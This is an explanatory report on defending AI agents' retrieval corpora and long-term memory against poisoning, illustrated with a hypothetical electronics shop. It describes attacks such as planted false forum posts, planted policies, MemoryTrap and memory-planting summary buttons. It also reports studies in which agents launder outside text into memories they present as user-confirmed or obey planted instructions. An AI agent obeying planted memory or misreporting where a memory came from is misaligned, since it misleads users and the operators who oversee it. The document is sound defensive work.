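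*DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure, while the agent is running, how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour. Removing one memory at a time, as Counterfactual Composition Testing does with documents, requires replaying the whole task once for each memory. If the agent retrieves ten memories and a task takes 20 model calls, that is 200 extra calls. An operator might accept this before a large payment, but not for every customer question.

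## Why keep retrieval corpora separate, and what does it cost?

The checks described so far apply to texts that are already in the same store. An operator can act before that point by sorting texts into collections by trust, owner or purpose and searching each collection separately. This is called corpus isolation. The electronics shop, for example, could put staff pages in one collection and forum posts in another.

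The case for doing so starts from how a shared index ranks texts. As the online glossary Understanding Data points out, when a public crawl and internal documents share an index, one relevance score decides between them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. A secure search should return only

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

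Here D is the corpus, q is the query, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance, and P(u, d) is a rule that permits or denies document d to user u. Ordinary retrieval applies the relevance threshold but not P. Arceo and Narsing were concerned with confidentiality, but an operator could also use P to exclude texts nobody has reviewed.

### Four false posts in five places

Suppose an attacker adds four false posts about laptop returns to the shop's forum, and the agent retrieves five passages per question. The table compares one shared index with a system that searches the two collections separately and reserves three places for staff pages. The similarity scores are invented.

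| Place | One shared index | Three places reserved for staff pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laptop returns policy (0.96) | Laptop returns policy (0.96) |
| 2 | False forum post (0.94) | Phone returns policy (0.80) |
| 3 | False forum post (0.93) | Warranty repairs (0.64) |
| 4 | False forum post (0.92) | False forum post (0.94) |
| 5 | False forum post (0.91) | False forum post (0.93) |

In the shared index, the false posts take four of the five places. With the quota they take two, and adding 400 more posts would not increase that number. In general, if r of the k places are reserved for the reviewed corpus, an attacker who can write only to the public corpus gets at most k − r.

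Even with the quota, the two false posts outnumber the correct answer, because only one of the three staff pages covers the customer's question about laptop returns. In Mohanty and colleagues' test, cutting the planted passages from four in five to two in five roughly halved the attack success rate. A similar drop would help the shop, but many customers would still get the wrong answer.

Even one false post may be enough for an attack to succeed. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested a single poisoned passage that was always among the results. The attack stayed effective when the researchers added more clean passages or moved the poisoned one within the top five. A quota that admits any public text therefore still allows this attack. For questions about its own policies, the shop would do better to reserve all five places for staff pages, and to use the forum only for questions such as how to quieten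 a noisy fan.

### Trust, ownership and purpose

The example separates texts by trust, according to whether outsiders can write them. A business may also want to separate them by owner, so that one customer's records never reach another customer's session. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises customers to partition an agent's memory by session, user, tenant (an organisation that shares the service with others), agent or group, depending on which boundaries matter for the work. It warns against sharing memory by default, but allows shared partitions, such as product knowledge that every support agent reads, if someone has designed and authorised them.

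Partitioning a corpus by owner would stop attacks like MINJA, in which one user's queries plant records that another user's session retrieves. It would not protect a user whose own agent reads and remembers a false web page, because that record is stored in the user's own partition.

Separating corpora by purpose keeps facts the agent may report apart from rules it must follow. In the Semantic Norm Drift experiment, uploads went into the same store as the company's policies, so the planted document could reach the agents as a policy. If the agents had taken their rules only from a collection closed to uploads, the document could have reached them only as background. They might still have obeyed it, because a model may follow text that reads like a policy wherever it came from. Idan Habler of Cisco, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*,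 similarly advises organisations to isolate the system prompt from data that users control.

The shop could combine these divisions by keeping each customer's address in that customer's partition, product facts in a shared collection, and refund rules in a separate collection that only managers can change.

### Indexes, namespaces, filters and quotas

An operator can separate collections without giving each one its own database. The boundary can be an index, a namespace (a named partition inside a shared service) or a filtered view, according to *Knowledge needs a meta-knowledge layer* by the database company Pinecone. These options differ in what they enforce and how they fail.

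| Means | What it enforces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | A search of one index cannot return text from another | The system searches the wrong index, or someone loads a document into it |
| Namespaces | A search covers one named partition | Faulty code builds the wrong name |
| Filter before the search | Only texts with a permitted label compete | The label is missing or wrong, or one piece of code omits the filter |
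| Filter after the search | Forbidden texts never reach the model | Forbidden texts crowd permitted ones out of the candidate list |
| Quota when merging results | Each collection gets a fixed number of places | A false text that gets a place can still decide the answer |

The safest boundaries don't depend on the application code being correct. AWS describes permissions that limit each agent to certain namespaces, so the access system refuses the request if the agent's code builds the wrong name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an operator who stores embeddings in PostgreSQL can use the database's existing row-level security, which controls which rows each user may see.

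*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared filters enforced by the database with filters in application code, simulating 1,000 queries under conditions meant to imitate real filter bugs. The application filters leaked in two queries (0.2%) and the database filter in none. The difference could easily be chance, and the leak rate depends on which bugs the simulation included. The better argument for enforcement in the database is that it still applies when a programmer forgets to add a filter in the application.

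When a system filters matters as much as where it filters. If it retrieves five texts and then removes forum posts, the model gets nothing when five forum posts outrank every staff page. Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with a system that fetched five times as many texts as it needed and then filtered them. Recall@5, the share of the right texts that reached the top five, fell from 1.0 with 100 chunks in the corpus to 0.1 with 1,000, 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000.

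Recall fell in exact proportion as the corpus grew, as it would if one tenant kept only a few documents while the others added many more. A tenant who owned a third of the corpus at every size would have about eight texts among 25 candidates and would lose much less recall. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search, which avoids the problem.

A quota also requires separate searches. If the shop ran one search for five texts and then tried to reserve three places for the phone and warranty pages, those pages wouldn't be in the results.

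Some newer designs build the boundary into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform embeddings differently for each access policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. These schemes reduce the need for filters, but someone still has to assign each document to the right policy.

### What the tests measured

No published controlled test appears to have examined whether separating corpora by trust, or setting a quota, reduces poisoning. The case for these measures rests mainly on the design argument and on official guidance, some of which addresses a different risk. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to outside tools, reports that OWASP warns against carelessly mixing data with different access restrictions in one vector index, and that Amazon recommends separate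 indexes or namespace filters. Both address data leaking from one tenant to another.

The nearest experiment, by Arceo and Narsing, also measures leakage. They created three simulated tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and ran 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Without access rules, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one chunk the user had no right to see, but none did with the rules in place. Another 90 queries added a prompt injection, and 62% to 80% of them retrieved another tenant's data without the rules, while none did with them. The rules added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to confirm who the user was.

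This is good evidence for separating corpora by owner. A filter that stops the finance team from reading engineering documents also blocks any text planted among those documents. But it would still admit text planted among the finance team's own documents. The experiment also doesn't cover the shop, where the agent is supposed to read both staff pages and the forum.

A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could put the same documents and planted texts first in one index and then in two, and compare attack success rates and accuracy on clean questions.

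### Labels that last between sessions

A provenance label can record where a text came from without moving it to another collection. Ahad and colleagues use one in MP-IFC (Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control), the third of their defences against Semantic Norm Drift. It makes two changes to a system:

1. When someone uploads a document from outside, the system writes "external" in the document's stored metadata.
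2. When an agent retrieves a document with that label, the system deletes any wording that tells the agent to include a particular data field, and passes on the rest.

They compared MP-IFC with FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES labels the results of an agent's tool calls. If an untrusted result would lower the trust level of the whole conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable, which the agent can pass to another tool without reading its contents. FIDES blocks any later action that the labels don't permit.

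The comparison covered 22 documents and five models, which makes 110 pairs.

| Measure | FIDES | MP-IFC |
|---|---|---|
| Label stored with the document | 0 of 110 | 110 of 110 |
| Attacks blocked in the first session | 108 of 110 | 108 of 110 |
| Attacks blocked in the next session | 9 of 110 | 107 of 110 |
| Blocked in the next session, where the attack could do harm | 0 of 101 | 98 of 101 |

Ahad and colleagues report that FIDES lost its label between sessions in 101 of the 110 pairs. Their table shows that it stored no labels at all, and that the attack did no harm anyway in the other nine pairs. FIDES was built for use within a session, where it did as well as MP-IFC. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run by design, and suggests running it on top of a system that stores them, such as MemLineage, which attaches the label to the memory entry.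 NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), saves its record of untrusted data when a session ends and reloads it in a later one.

The figure of 107 out of 110 needs some caution. In a separate set of 55 demonstrations, the label survived every time, but the deletion step often failed to stop the harm:

| Documents | Model | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | All five | 24 of 24 |
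| Health records | Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 7 |
| Health records | OLMo 2 7B | 6 of 8 |
| Health records | Mistral 7B | 1 of 8 |
| Health records | gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 8 |

That is 38 of 55, or 69%, though Ahad and colleagues advise against pooling the rows because the failures are concentrated in two models. They say these two "high-parameter" models inferred the forbidden identifiers from medical vocabulary in earlier outputs. Size can't explain the failures, since Mistral 7B is smaller than the Llama model that blocked everything. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, unless the larger comparison included few of these health-record cases or counted blocks differently.

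The deletion step is narrow, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reword a document to avoid it. It also wouldn't protect the shop, because the false forum post only states a number and would reach the model unchanged, with its label intact. The shop could still use the label in other ways, such as enforcing a quota or keeping external text out of answers about policy.

### How a summary carries text into a trusted store

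Suppose the agent reads the false forum post while helping a customer, and at the end of the session saves the note "laptop returns: 90 days". Because the agent wrote the note, the system files it with the shop's internal records. The outsider's claim is now in the trusted collection, where it can take one of the reserved places. Ahad and colleagues admit that MP-IFC has this gap, because it labels a summary of an external document as internal.

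Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had six language models write compact memories from a mixture of user instructions and outside text. In cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The prompt behind these figures asked for helpful memories but did not mention tracking sources, so a prompt that asked for this might do better. Filtering the finished memories for injected instructions made no difference in the main tests, because no recognisable instructions remained in them.

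*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies two laundering routes besides the agent's own summary. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker wrote, as the shop's crawler does when it copies a page. An attacker can also plant several texts that appear to confirm one another. Louck tested five approaches on eight models, counting how often a poisoned memory led to an action such as a payment. "After laundering" is the average over all three routes.

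| Defence | Attack success, direct | Attack success, after laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of what each memory came from | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within one session, as in FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| Origin fixed when the memory is written | 0% | 0% |

The row for single-session labels matches the row for no defence because such systems treat stored memory as clean. The last row shows Louck's own system, TMA-NM, on a benchmark he built. It had no failures in 192 trials of each kind, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%. The result also depends on the system having correct information about the channel through which each text arrived.

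TMA-NM and PPMF, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, share a principle. A memory should have no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(source) : the source supports the claim }

The platform keeps the source records, and the model can't edit them. A summary's claim that its contents were "confirmed by the user" therefore has no effect unless the platform recorded a confirmation. PPMF lets external text support a read action, but requires a user-confirmed memory for a purchase or deletion. In tests where the source records were intact, no unauthorised high-risk action got past PPMF.

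Both systems protect the agent's actions but do little to protect its answers. Under either one, a forum post couldn't trigger a refund, but the agent could still tell a customer that she has 90 days. Louck says his system doesn't block false answers.

Applying the rule to whole summaries would soon make most of them untrusted. If each retrieved text has a 10% chance of being external, a summary of five independently retrieved texts has a 41% chance of including at least one external text. Under the shop's quota of two forum posts per question, every summary would include external text. Xu and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to each claim, so a staff page's claim keeps its authority even when a forum post appears in the same summary. The system then has to work out which source supports which claim. When that is unclear, PPMF assumes the least trusted candidate source.

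When a session outgrows the context window, a coding agent replaces the earlier text with a summary that never passes through a memory store. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this is harder to control than memory, because the summariser has to process everything in the window, whereas a memory manager chooses what to store and a designer can add a check to that choice. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) addresses this problem by giving the component that authorises actions the user's messages, complete and in order, so that it doesn't depend on the summary.

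Dash and colleagues recommend addressing the problem when the agent writes to memory, by not treating external content as equal to a logged-in user's input. They propose this as a design principle and did not test it.

### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of separate corpora is missed answers. If a customer asks whether a known fan fault entitles her to a refund, the fault may appear only in the forum and the refund rule only on a staff page, so searching just one collection finds half the answer. Searching both and merging the results solves this, but if three of the five places are reserved for staff pages, a question that only the forum answers will bring back three irrelevant passages.

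The less trusted source is sometimes right. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that limits how far a low-trust source can change what the agent believes. The system resisted a false claim from the web, but it also rejected a genuine correction from the web and answered wrongly where an undefended system answered correctly. If a manufacturer's website announces a recall before the shop's staff have updated their page, the shop's agent could wrongly reject the recall notice.

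A system that searches only one collection per question has to choose the right one. Pinecone gives the example of a customer with a broken toaster. The retail warranty lasts 24 months, but this toaster came through an energy company's programme with a 12-month limit. Both warranties match the question, so the agent has to find out how the customer got the toaster before it can choose. Pinecone proposes writing a description of each collection that covers its purpose, its limits and what the agent must know before searching it. It concedes that these descriptions take work to write and can become outdated. *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (2025) studies systems that choose sources separately for each query. The chance of missing a necessary collection grows when a question needs more than one. If a router finds each necessary collection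 95% of the time, independently, it finds both collections for a two-collection question about 90% of the time.

More collections also need more maintenance. Arceo and Narsing note that copying the whole system for each tenant makes costs grow with the number of tenants, and they share one language model among all tenants because only the retrieved text needs to be kept separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that changing the embedding model invalidates every earlier similarity without any visible error, so an operator with ten indexes has to re-embed all ten and record which model each one uses.

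Separation can also help a poisoned text by removing the texts that compete with it. The false forum post ranks below the shop's returns policy in the shared index, but first in a collection of forum posts alone. The quota limits the damage there, but no quota applies to the trusted collection, where a text planted by an attacker may have very few competitors.

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports that one planted rule, making up 1.6% of a small collection of rules, appeared in the results for about 85% of prompts. When planted rules made up 7.7% of the collection, the average prompt retrieved 2.65 of them, and adding more had little further effect. Those percentages fit a collection of 60 genuine rules with one and then five planted ones. But a manager can read a collection that small in an afternoon. The shop could require a named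 person to approve every change to its refund rules, which would be impossible for a forum that receives hundreds of posts a day.

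## What does it mean to run a knowledge base as a production system?

Requiring a named person to approve every change takes staff time, so a business has good reason to ask whether anyone attempts these attacks outside a laboratory. Microsoft found companies that do, although the cases were more like advertising than crime.

### Attempts and demonstrations

Microsoft (2026) described how companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of people's AI assistants. Most used a web page button that offered an AI summary. Clicking it opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to trust the company in future. Microsoft's researchers examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 such requests from 31 companies.

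These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft calls the practice widespread, but we can't calculate a rate from the 50 examples without knowing how many links it examined. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out buttons on web pages that nobody shared by email.

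Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons is marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. The electronics shop crawls product pages from manufacturers, who have much the same motive.

The other well-known case is a demonstration of the Claude Code weakness described earlier, which OWASP calls MemoryTrap. Installing a software package could change the coding agent's persistent memory. According to Cisco, its researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a set phrase, and the agent obeyed on every prompt. With a different planted memory, it advised a developer to keep a secret access key in the project's source code and gave no warning. Anthropic has since fixed the weakness, and neither Cisco nor OWASP reports that anyone used it against real users.

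During the disclosure, Anthropic told Cisco that Claude Code treats the user of the machine as fully trusted. Programs that run under the user's account may therefore change its settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking the software they install. Many other programs trust the user in the same way. But developers routinely run other people's code under their own accounts, so in practice the people who wrote that code can also write to the agent's memory.

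Both cases concern an assistant's memory, not a company's document corpus. They show that some businesses want to influence what assistants remember and that researchers found one way to do it in a widely used product. Neither shows how often such attempts succeed.

### Why a new document is like a new release

Suppose the shop cuts its returns period for laptops to 14 days. Once the new policy page is in the index, the agent gives the next customer a different answer, although nobody has changed its code or model. If a programmer had made the same change in the refund software, a colleague would normally have reviewed it, a test would have run, and the old version would still be on file. An employee who edits the policy page can have the same effect on customers without any of those precautions.

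A change to the corpus can change the agent's behaviour, so it deserves the same controls as a software release. In his interview with Help Net Security, Habler makes a similar argument for memory. He wants companies to govern it as they do passwords and system settings, with a known origin, an expiry date and explicit authorisation, and to treat retrieval indexes as important operational data. He also warns that people mistake persistence for accuracy, when an old entry may be a successful manipulation that nobody has removed.

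OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, recommends version control and peer review for prompts, scripts and memory definitions, "just as for code". "Memory definitions" presumably means the rules for what an agent stores, since nobody could peer-review every entry. For system prompts and agent settings, OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* goes further and recommends that different people write, review and deploy each change. Extending these recommendations to knowledge-base documents, such as a shop's returns policy, is a small step because the model reads retrieved documents as well as system prompts.

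### One page from draft to removal

The table follows the shop's new returns policy through these controls.

| Step | What the shop does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Names the returns manager as the page's owner | Nobody knows who can confirm the rule |
| Write access | Lets only two managers change the policy collection | A crawler or forum user adds a "policy" |
| Review | Has the second manager check the page against the decision | One mistaken or stolen account changes a rule |
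| Staging | Adds the page to a copy of the index and runs test queries | The page conflicts with others or displaces them |
| Version | Saves the page as version 8 and keeps version 7 | Nobody can tell what the page said last month |
| Release | Switches the agent to the new index in one step | Customers get answers from a half-updated index |
| Log | Records the release and the passages behind each answer | Staff can't find the customers who got a wrong answer |
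| Expiry | Asks the owner to confirm the page again in a year | An outdated rule stays in use |
| Rollback | Switches the agent back to the previous release | A bad page stays live while staff investigate |

Each version of the knowledge base should include the chunk size and embedding model as well as the documents. Both settings affect which passages rank highest, so the shop can't reproduce last month's answers from last month's documents alone.

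The retrieval log is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a false passage about laptop returns was live for six days, and the agent answered 500 questions a day, 1% of them about laptop returns. Staff can use the log to find the 30 or so customers who may have received the wrong answer, instead of searching all 3,000 conversations.

An expiry date works better as a reminder than as an automatic deletion, which could remove the shop's returns policy while the owner is on holiday. Automatic deletion suits customer memories better, because the shop often has no further use for them. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary, suggests letting unverified entries decay. Limiting decay to those entries would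 keep old but confirmed records. An attacker's entry still works until it expires, so a 30-day limit allows up to 30 days of harm.

### What test queries can catch

In staging, the shop puts the same questions to the current index and to a copy that contains the new page. A useful first number is the share of questions whose results change:

change = (1/n) Σ_q 1[ E_old(q) ≠ E_new(q) ]

Here n is the number of test questions, and E_old(q) and E_new(q) are the top k results for question q before and after the change. Suppose the shop has 200 test questions and six are about laptop returns, so the new policy should change the results for about six. If it changes 40, the page is affecting results for unrelated questions, and someone should find out why before the release. For a single new passage, this is close to the count that Pathak and Sharma's gate uses to stop hubs, so a team with a staging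 index can run a rough version of that check with little extra work.

The shop needs to check the answers as well as the rankings. For the six questions about laptop returns, staging might show that the agent retrieves the new page together with three older ones that still list 30 days. The shop can then retire the old pages in the same release, instead of learning about the conflict from a customer complaint.

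A fixed list of test questions can easily miss an attack on a question it leaves out, because texts planted for one question, as in *PoisonedRAG*, rarely turn up for others. The shop could also write a few questions from each new document and compare the system's answers with and without that document. For the false forum post, the obvious question is how long customers have to return a laptop, and the answer would change from 30 days to 90. This check takes only a few model calls per document and doesn't require guessing the attacker's target. It looks promising, but nobody appears to have published a test of how many planted documents it would catch.

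Teams can keep the questions that exposed past failures and run them again after every change. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage tool, turns known ways of abusing an agent into tests that run again when a team changes the agent's prompts, model, tools, memory or retrieval sources. Such tests are good at catching old weaknesses that have returned but reveal little about new ones. Tests of memory have to run over at least two sessions.

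### Rolling back a memory

Restoring an earlier release of a document corpus is fairly easy, because the originals still exist and staff can reapply the good changes. An agent's memory has no separate originals, and it grows with every conversation.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* recommends taking snapshots of memory so that operators can restore a validated state. Suppose the shop's agent saves 40 notes a day, a false note enters memory on the first of the month, and staff discover it on the 21st. Restoring the last snapshot from before the attack would remove the false note along with about 800 legitimate ones. Deleting only the false note would keep the 800, but some of those may repeat its false claim or describe decisions the agent based on it.

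The alternative is to remove the note and everything that came from it. This requires a record of which earlier memories each new memory came from; OWASP calls this knowledge lineage. The audit trail in AWS's memory service also helps. AWS says the service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so investigators can reconstruct the sequence of changes.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* proposes a circuit breaker for false information that an agent has written itself. When a check finds a fabrication, the system flags every memory that agent wrote in the current session and tells other agents to discard any they may have read. This suits a mistake that someone catches within minutes, but a planted memory may go unnoticed for weeks, and the operator would then have to re-check every session that retrieved it.

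A planted memory remains stored even when an agent refuses to obey it. Vaughan (2026) describes a July 2026 study in which researchers at the University of Washington tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with four models. Text planted in memory and instruction files succeeded more often than instructions injected from outside. The most capable models refused to carry out the planted instructions but left them in place for the next session, when a different model might read them. It would be safer for operators to log each refusal as an incident, rather than count it as a success, and then find and remove the entry responsible.

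Rollback also doesn't reverse effects outside the knowledge base. The shop can restore its corpus in seconds, but it can't easily recover the refunds it has already paid.

### What a signature proves

AWS recommends signing memory records to detect tampering. When the system writes a record m, it uses a secret key K to calculate a short code:

t = HMAC(K, m)

It stores t beside the record. When an agent reads the record, the system recalculates the code and compares it with t. If anyone has changed even one character of m, the two codes will almost certainly differ, and without the key nobody can feasibly calculate a code that matches the altered text. AWS calls the result a signature, but HMAC is strictly a message authentication code because the same key creates and checks it.

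A match therefore proves that a key holder signed this exact record, but not that the record was true when it was signed.

| What happened | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder without the key edits a record | Yes |
| An intruder without the key adds a record | Yes, if the agent rejects unsigned records |
| The agent saves a false claim from a forum post | No |
| A manager approves a false policy | No |
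| An intruder puts back an old signed version | Only if the system also checks which version is current |
| An intruder deletes a record | No, because there is nothing left to check |

Most attacks in this field resemble the third row, where the system signs the false record in the normal way. Signatures would help against an attacker who had broken into the storage. They might also have helped in a case like MemoryTrap, but only if programs running under the developer's account could not access the key.

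Cryptography is enough to show that a changed record fails its signature check, so no experiment is needed. How much signatures reduce poisoning in practice depends on how many attackers tamper with the database directly, which nobody seems to have measured.

### Checks and alarms in the official guidance

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists four sources of text in an agent's memory: users, tools, other agents, and the process that merges older memories into new ones. A company that checks only what users type leaves the other three unchecked. AWS recommends checking each entry's format first, then its content, then whether it fits the agent's current task. The system should block clearly harmful entries and hold doubtful ones for human review, with a record of the agent, session, time and source. AWS holds its customers responsible for preventing prompt injection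 in the memory service.

Official guidance also includes checks on truth, which are harder. OWASP's *Agentic AI* recommends comparing new knowledge with trusted sources before the agent stores it. A shop can check a delivery address against the customer's account, but it can't check its returns policy this way because the policy is itself the trusted source.

AWS recommends a grounding check, which scores an output by how well a reference text supports it. This is a sensible test for invented facts, but what it can detect depends on the reference. If the agent has just read the false forum post and the system uses the retrieved context as the reference, "laptop returns: 90 days" is well supported and passes. To catch the false claim, the shop would have to use only staff pages as the reference.

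AWS advises customers to set alarms for attempts to retrieve memories from another namespace, for rapid writes by one agent, and for a rise in rejected entries, but it gives no numerical limits. OWASP also recommends flagging memory that changes unusually often. The namespace alarm should not go off in normal use, because a well-built agent has no reason to search another customer's partition. The rapid-write alarm is less reliable. Loading 40 new manuals would set it off, and it would miss the single document in the Semantic Norm Drift experiment, which arrived in one write. Dominance alerts catch some of the cases these alarms miss, because they monitor what the retriever returns instead of how text got in.

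AWS also recommends exercises in which staff simulate memory poisoning. The shop could add a harmless false document to a staging copy, such as a warranty page for a product that doesn't exist, and see whether the checks stop it. If they don't, it can measure how long staff take to notice the page, trace it and remove everything the agent wrote because of it. This would give the shop figures for its own system, which published guidance can't provide. AWS rates the risk of skipping isolation or input checks as high and of skipping grounding checks as medium, but these are judgements, and it reports no attack success rates with and without the controls.

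### Agent Memory Guard

OWASP also has an open-source library for this purpose, Agent Memory Guard, which it describes on the package page as the reference implementation for ASI06. The library sits between an agent and its memory and checks every read and write. Its rules can allow an entry, remove part of it, quarantine it or block it.

The library looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords or personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of abnormal size. It also stores a fingerprint of any entry that should never change, such as a user's ID, and reports a mismatch. It logs each decision and can save snapshots for rollback. OWASP's *Other Projects* lists it as an incubator project, which means it is at an early stage.

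Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the library caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's own benchmark and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless entries. Its median delay was 59 microseconds, far faster than asking a language model, which matters in a busy service. It missed two access tokens in formats that its patterns didn't cover and one large record just below its size limit.

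The headline detection rate of 92.5% is little evidence of how well the library catches false facts, because none of the four categories of attack tested consists of plausible false statements. Judging by the published percentages, 12 of the 40 attacks involved leaked data and five involved abnormal size. The other 23 contained signs of injection or tampered with protected entries, and the library caught them all. The forum post about laptop returns is short and contains no command, secret or protected entry, so the library would probably let it through. In the sample policy on the project's page, the default action is to allow.

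Fifteen harmless entries are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 18%. Each test started with an empty memory, so the benchmark couldn't evaluate checks that compare an entry with its earlier value. Project leader Vaishnavi Gudur told Help Net Security that the current detectors are "a first layer", and tests against attackers who know the rules are still only planned.

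The package page for version 0.2.2 lists protection for vector stores, the databases of embeddings used for retrieval, as planned for version 0.4.0. A shop using version 0.2.2 could protect customer IDs and undo bad changes to memory, but would need other tools for its document index.

### Which controls have measured effects?

Most of the measurements cover automated checks that run when text enters a store. Pathak and Sharma measured how many hubs their gate stopped, Torres and colleagues measured how often their checklist let planted messages into memory, and Louck measured the effect of fixing a memory's origin when the system writes it. Each team tested its own design, mostly against attackers who had not adapted to it.

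Long experience with software and computer security supports the use of named owners, separate reviewers, versions, expiry dates and rollback. Some of these practices hardly need an experiment to justify them. If staff remove a false passage from the index, the agent can't retrieve it from there, and a version history makes the removal quicker. The benefit of human review is much less certain, because it depends on whether reviewers can recognise a planted document.

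The nearest evidence is discouraging, since the policies that Ahad and colleagues planted had passed a plausibility check by human raters and still caused violations. The researchers had discarded policies with low ratings, so the experiment doesn't show what share reviewers would catch. A proper test would mix planted and genuine documents, give half of the reviewers only the text and the other half its source and owner as well, and count how many planted and genuine documents each group approved.

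### Where review breaks down

Plausible documents are a problem mainly for reviewers who judge them only by reading them. The returns manager doesn't need to decide whether a 90-day limit sounds reasonable, because she knows whether she set one. Reviewers should therefore check a new policy with its named owner, using contact details from the staff directory rather than the document. A policy that no manager recognises shouldn't enter the collection.

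Volume is the harder objection. If the forum receives 300 posts a day and each takes three minutes to review, that is 15 hours of work a day. OWASP treats overloading human reviewers as a separate threat, and recommends ranking the queue by risk and approving low-risk items automatically. Attackers will try to make their posts look low-risk, so the ranking should depend more on where the text came from and what it could affect, such as a payment, than on how it reads. For the rest, the shop can approve a channel instead of each post, and keep forum posts in a separate corpus that the agent never searches for refund rules.

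The same approach works for some of the memories an agent writes itself. A manager can't approve a note after every conversation, but a customer can confirm her own address before the agent saves it, because she is the owner of that fact. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but concedes that people who don't suspect a problem may never look. Memory that several customers share has no such owner. The shop would need staff to approve each shared entry, or it could stop the agent from creating shared entries.

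Some attackers already have permission to write to the knowledge base. An employee with a grudge can change a policy, and so can anyone who steals an employee's password. If a different person must approve the change, one account is no longer enough, and the log identifies both accounts. In a shop with three staff, though, the author and the reviewer may be the same person on a busy Saturday. An emergency route that skips review is sometimes necessary, but someone should check those changes the next working day.

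The agent is also an insider, because it writes to memory all day with valid permissions, and it may be acting on a web page that an attacker wrote. AWS recommends restricting which accounts can write to each memory store. The shop's agent needs to save notes about customers but never needs to edit the refund rules, so its account shouldn't have permission to edit them.
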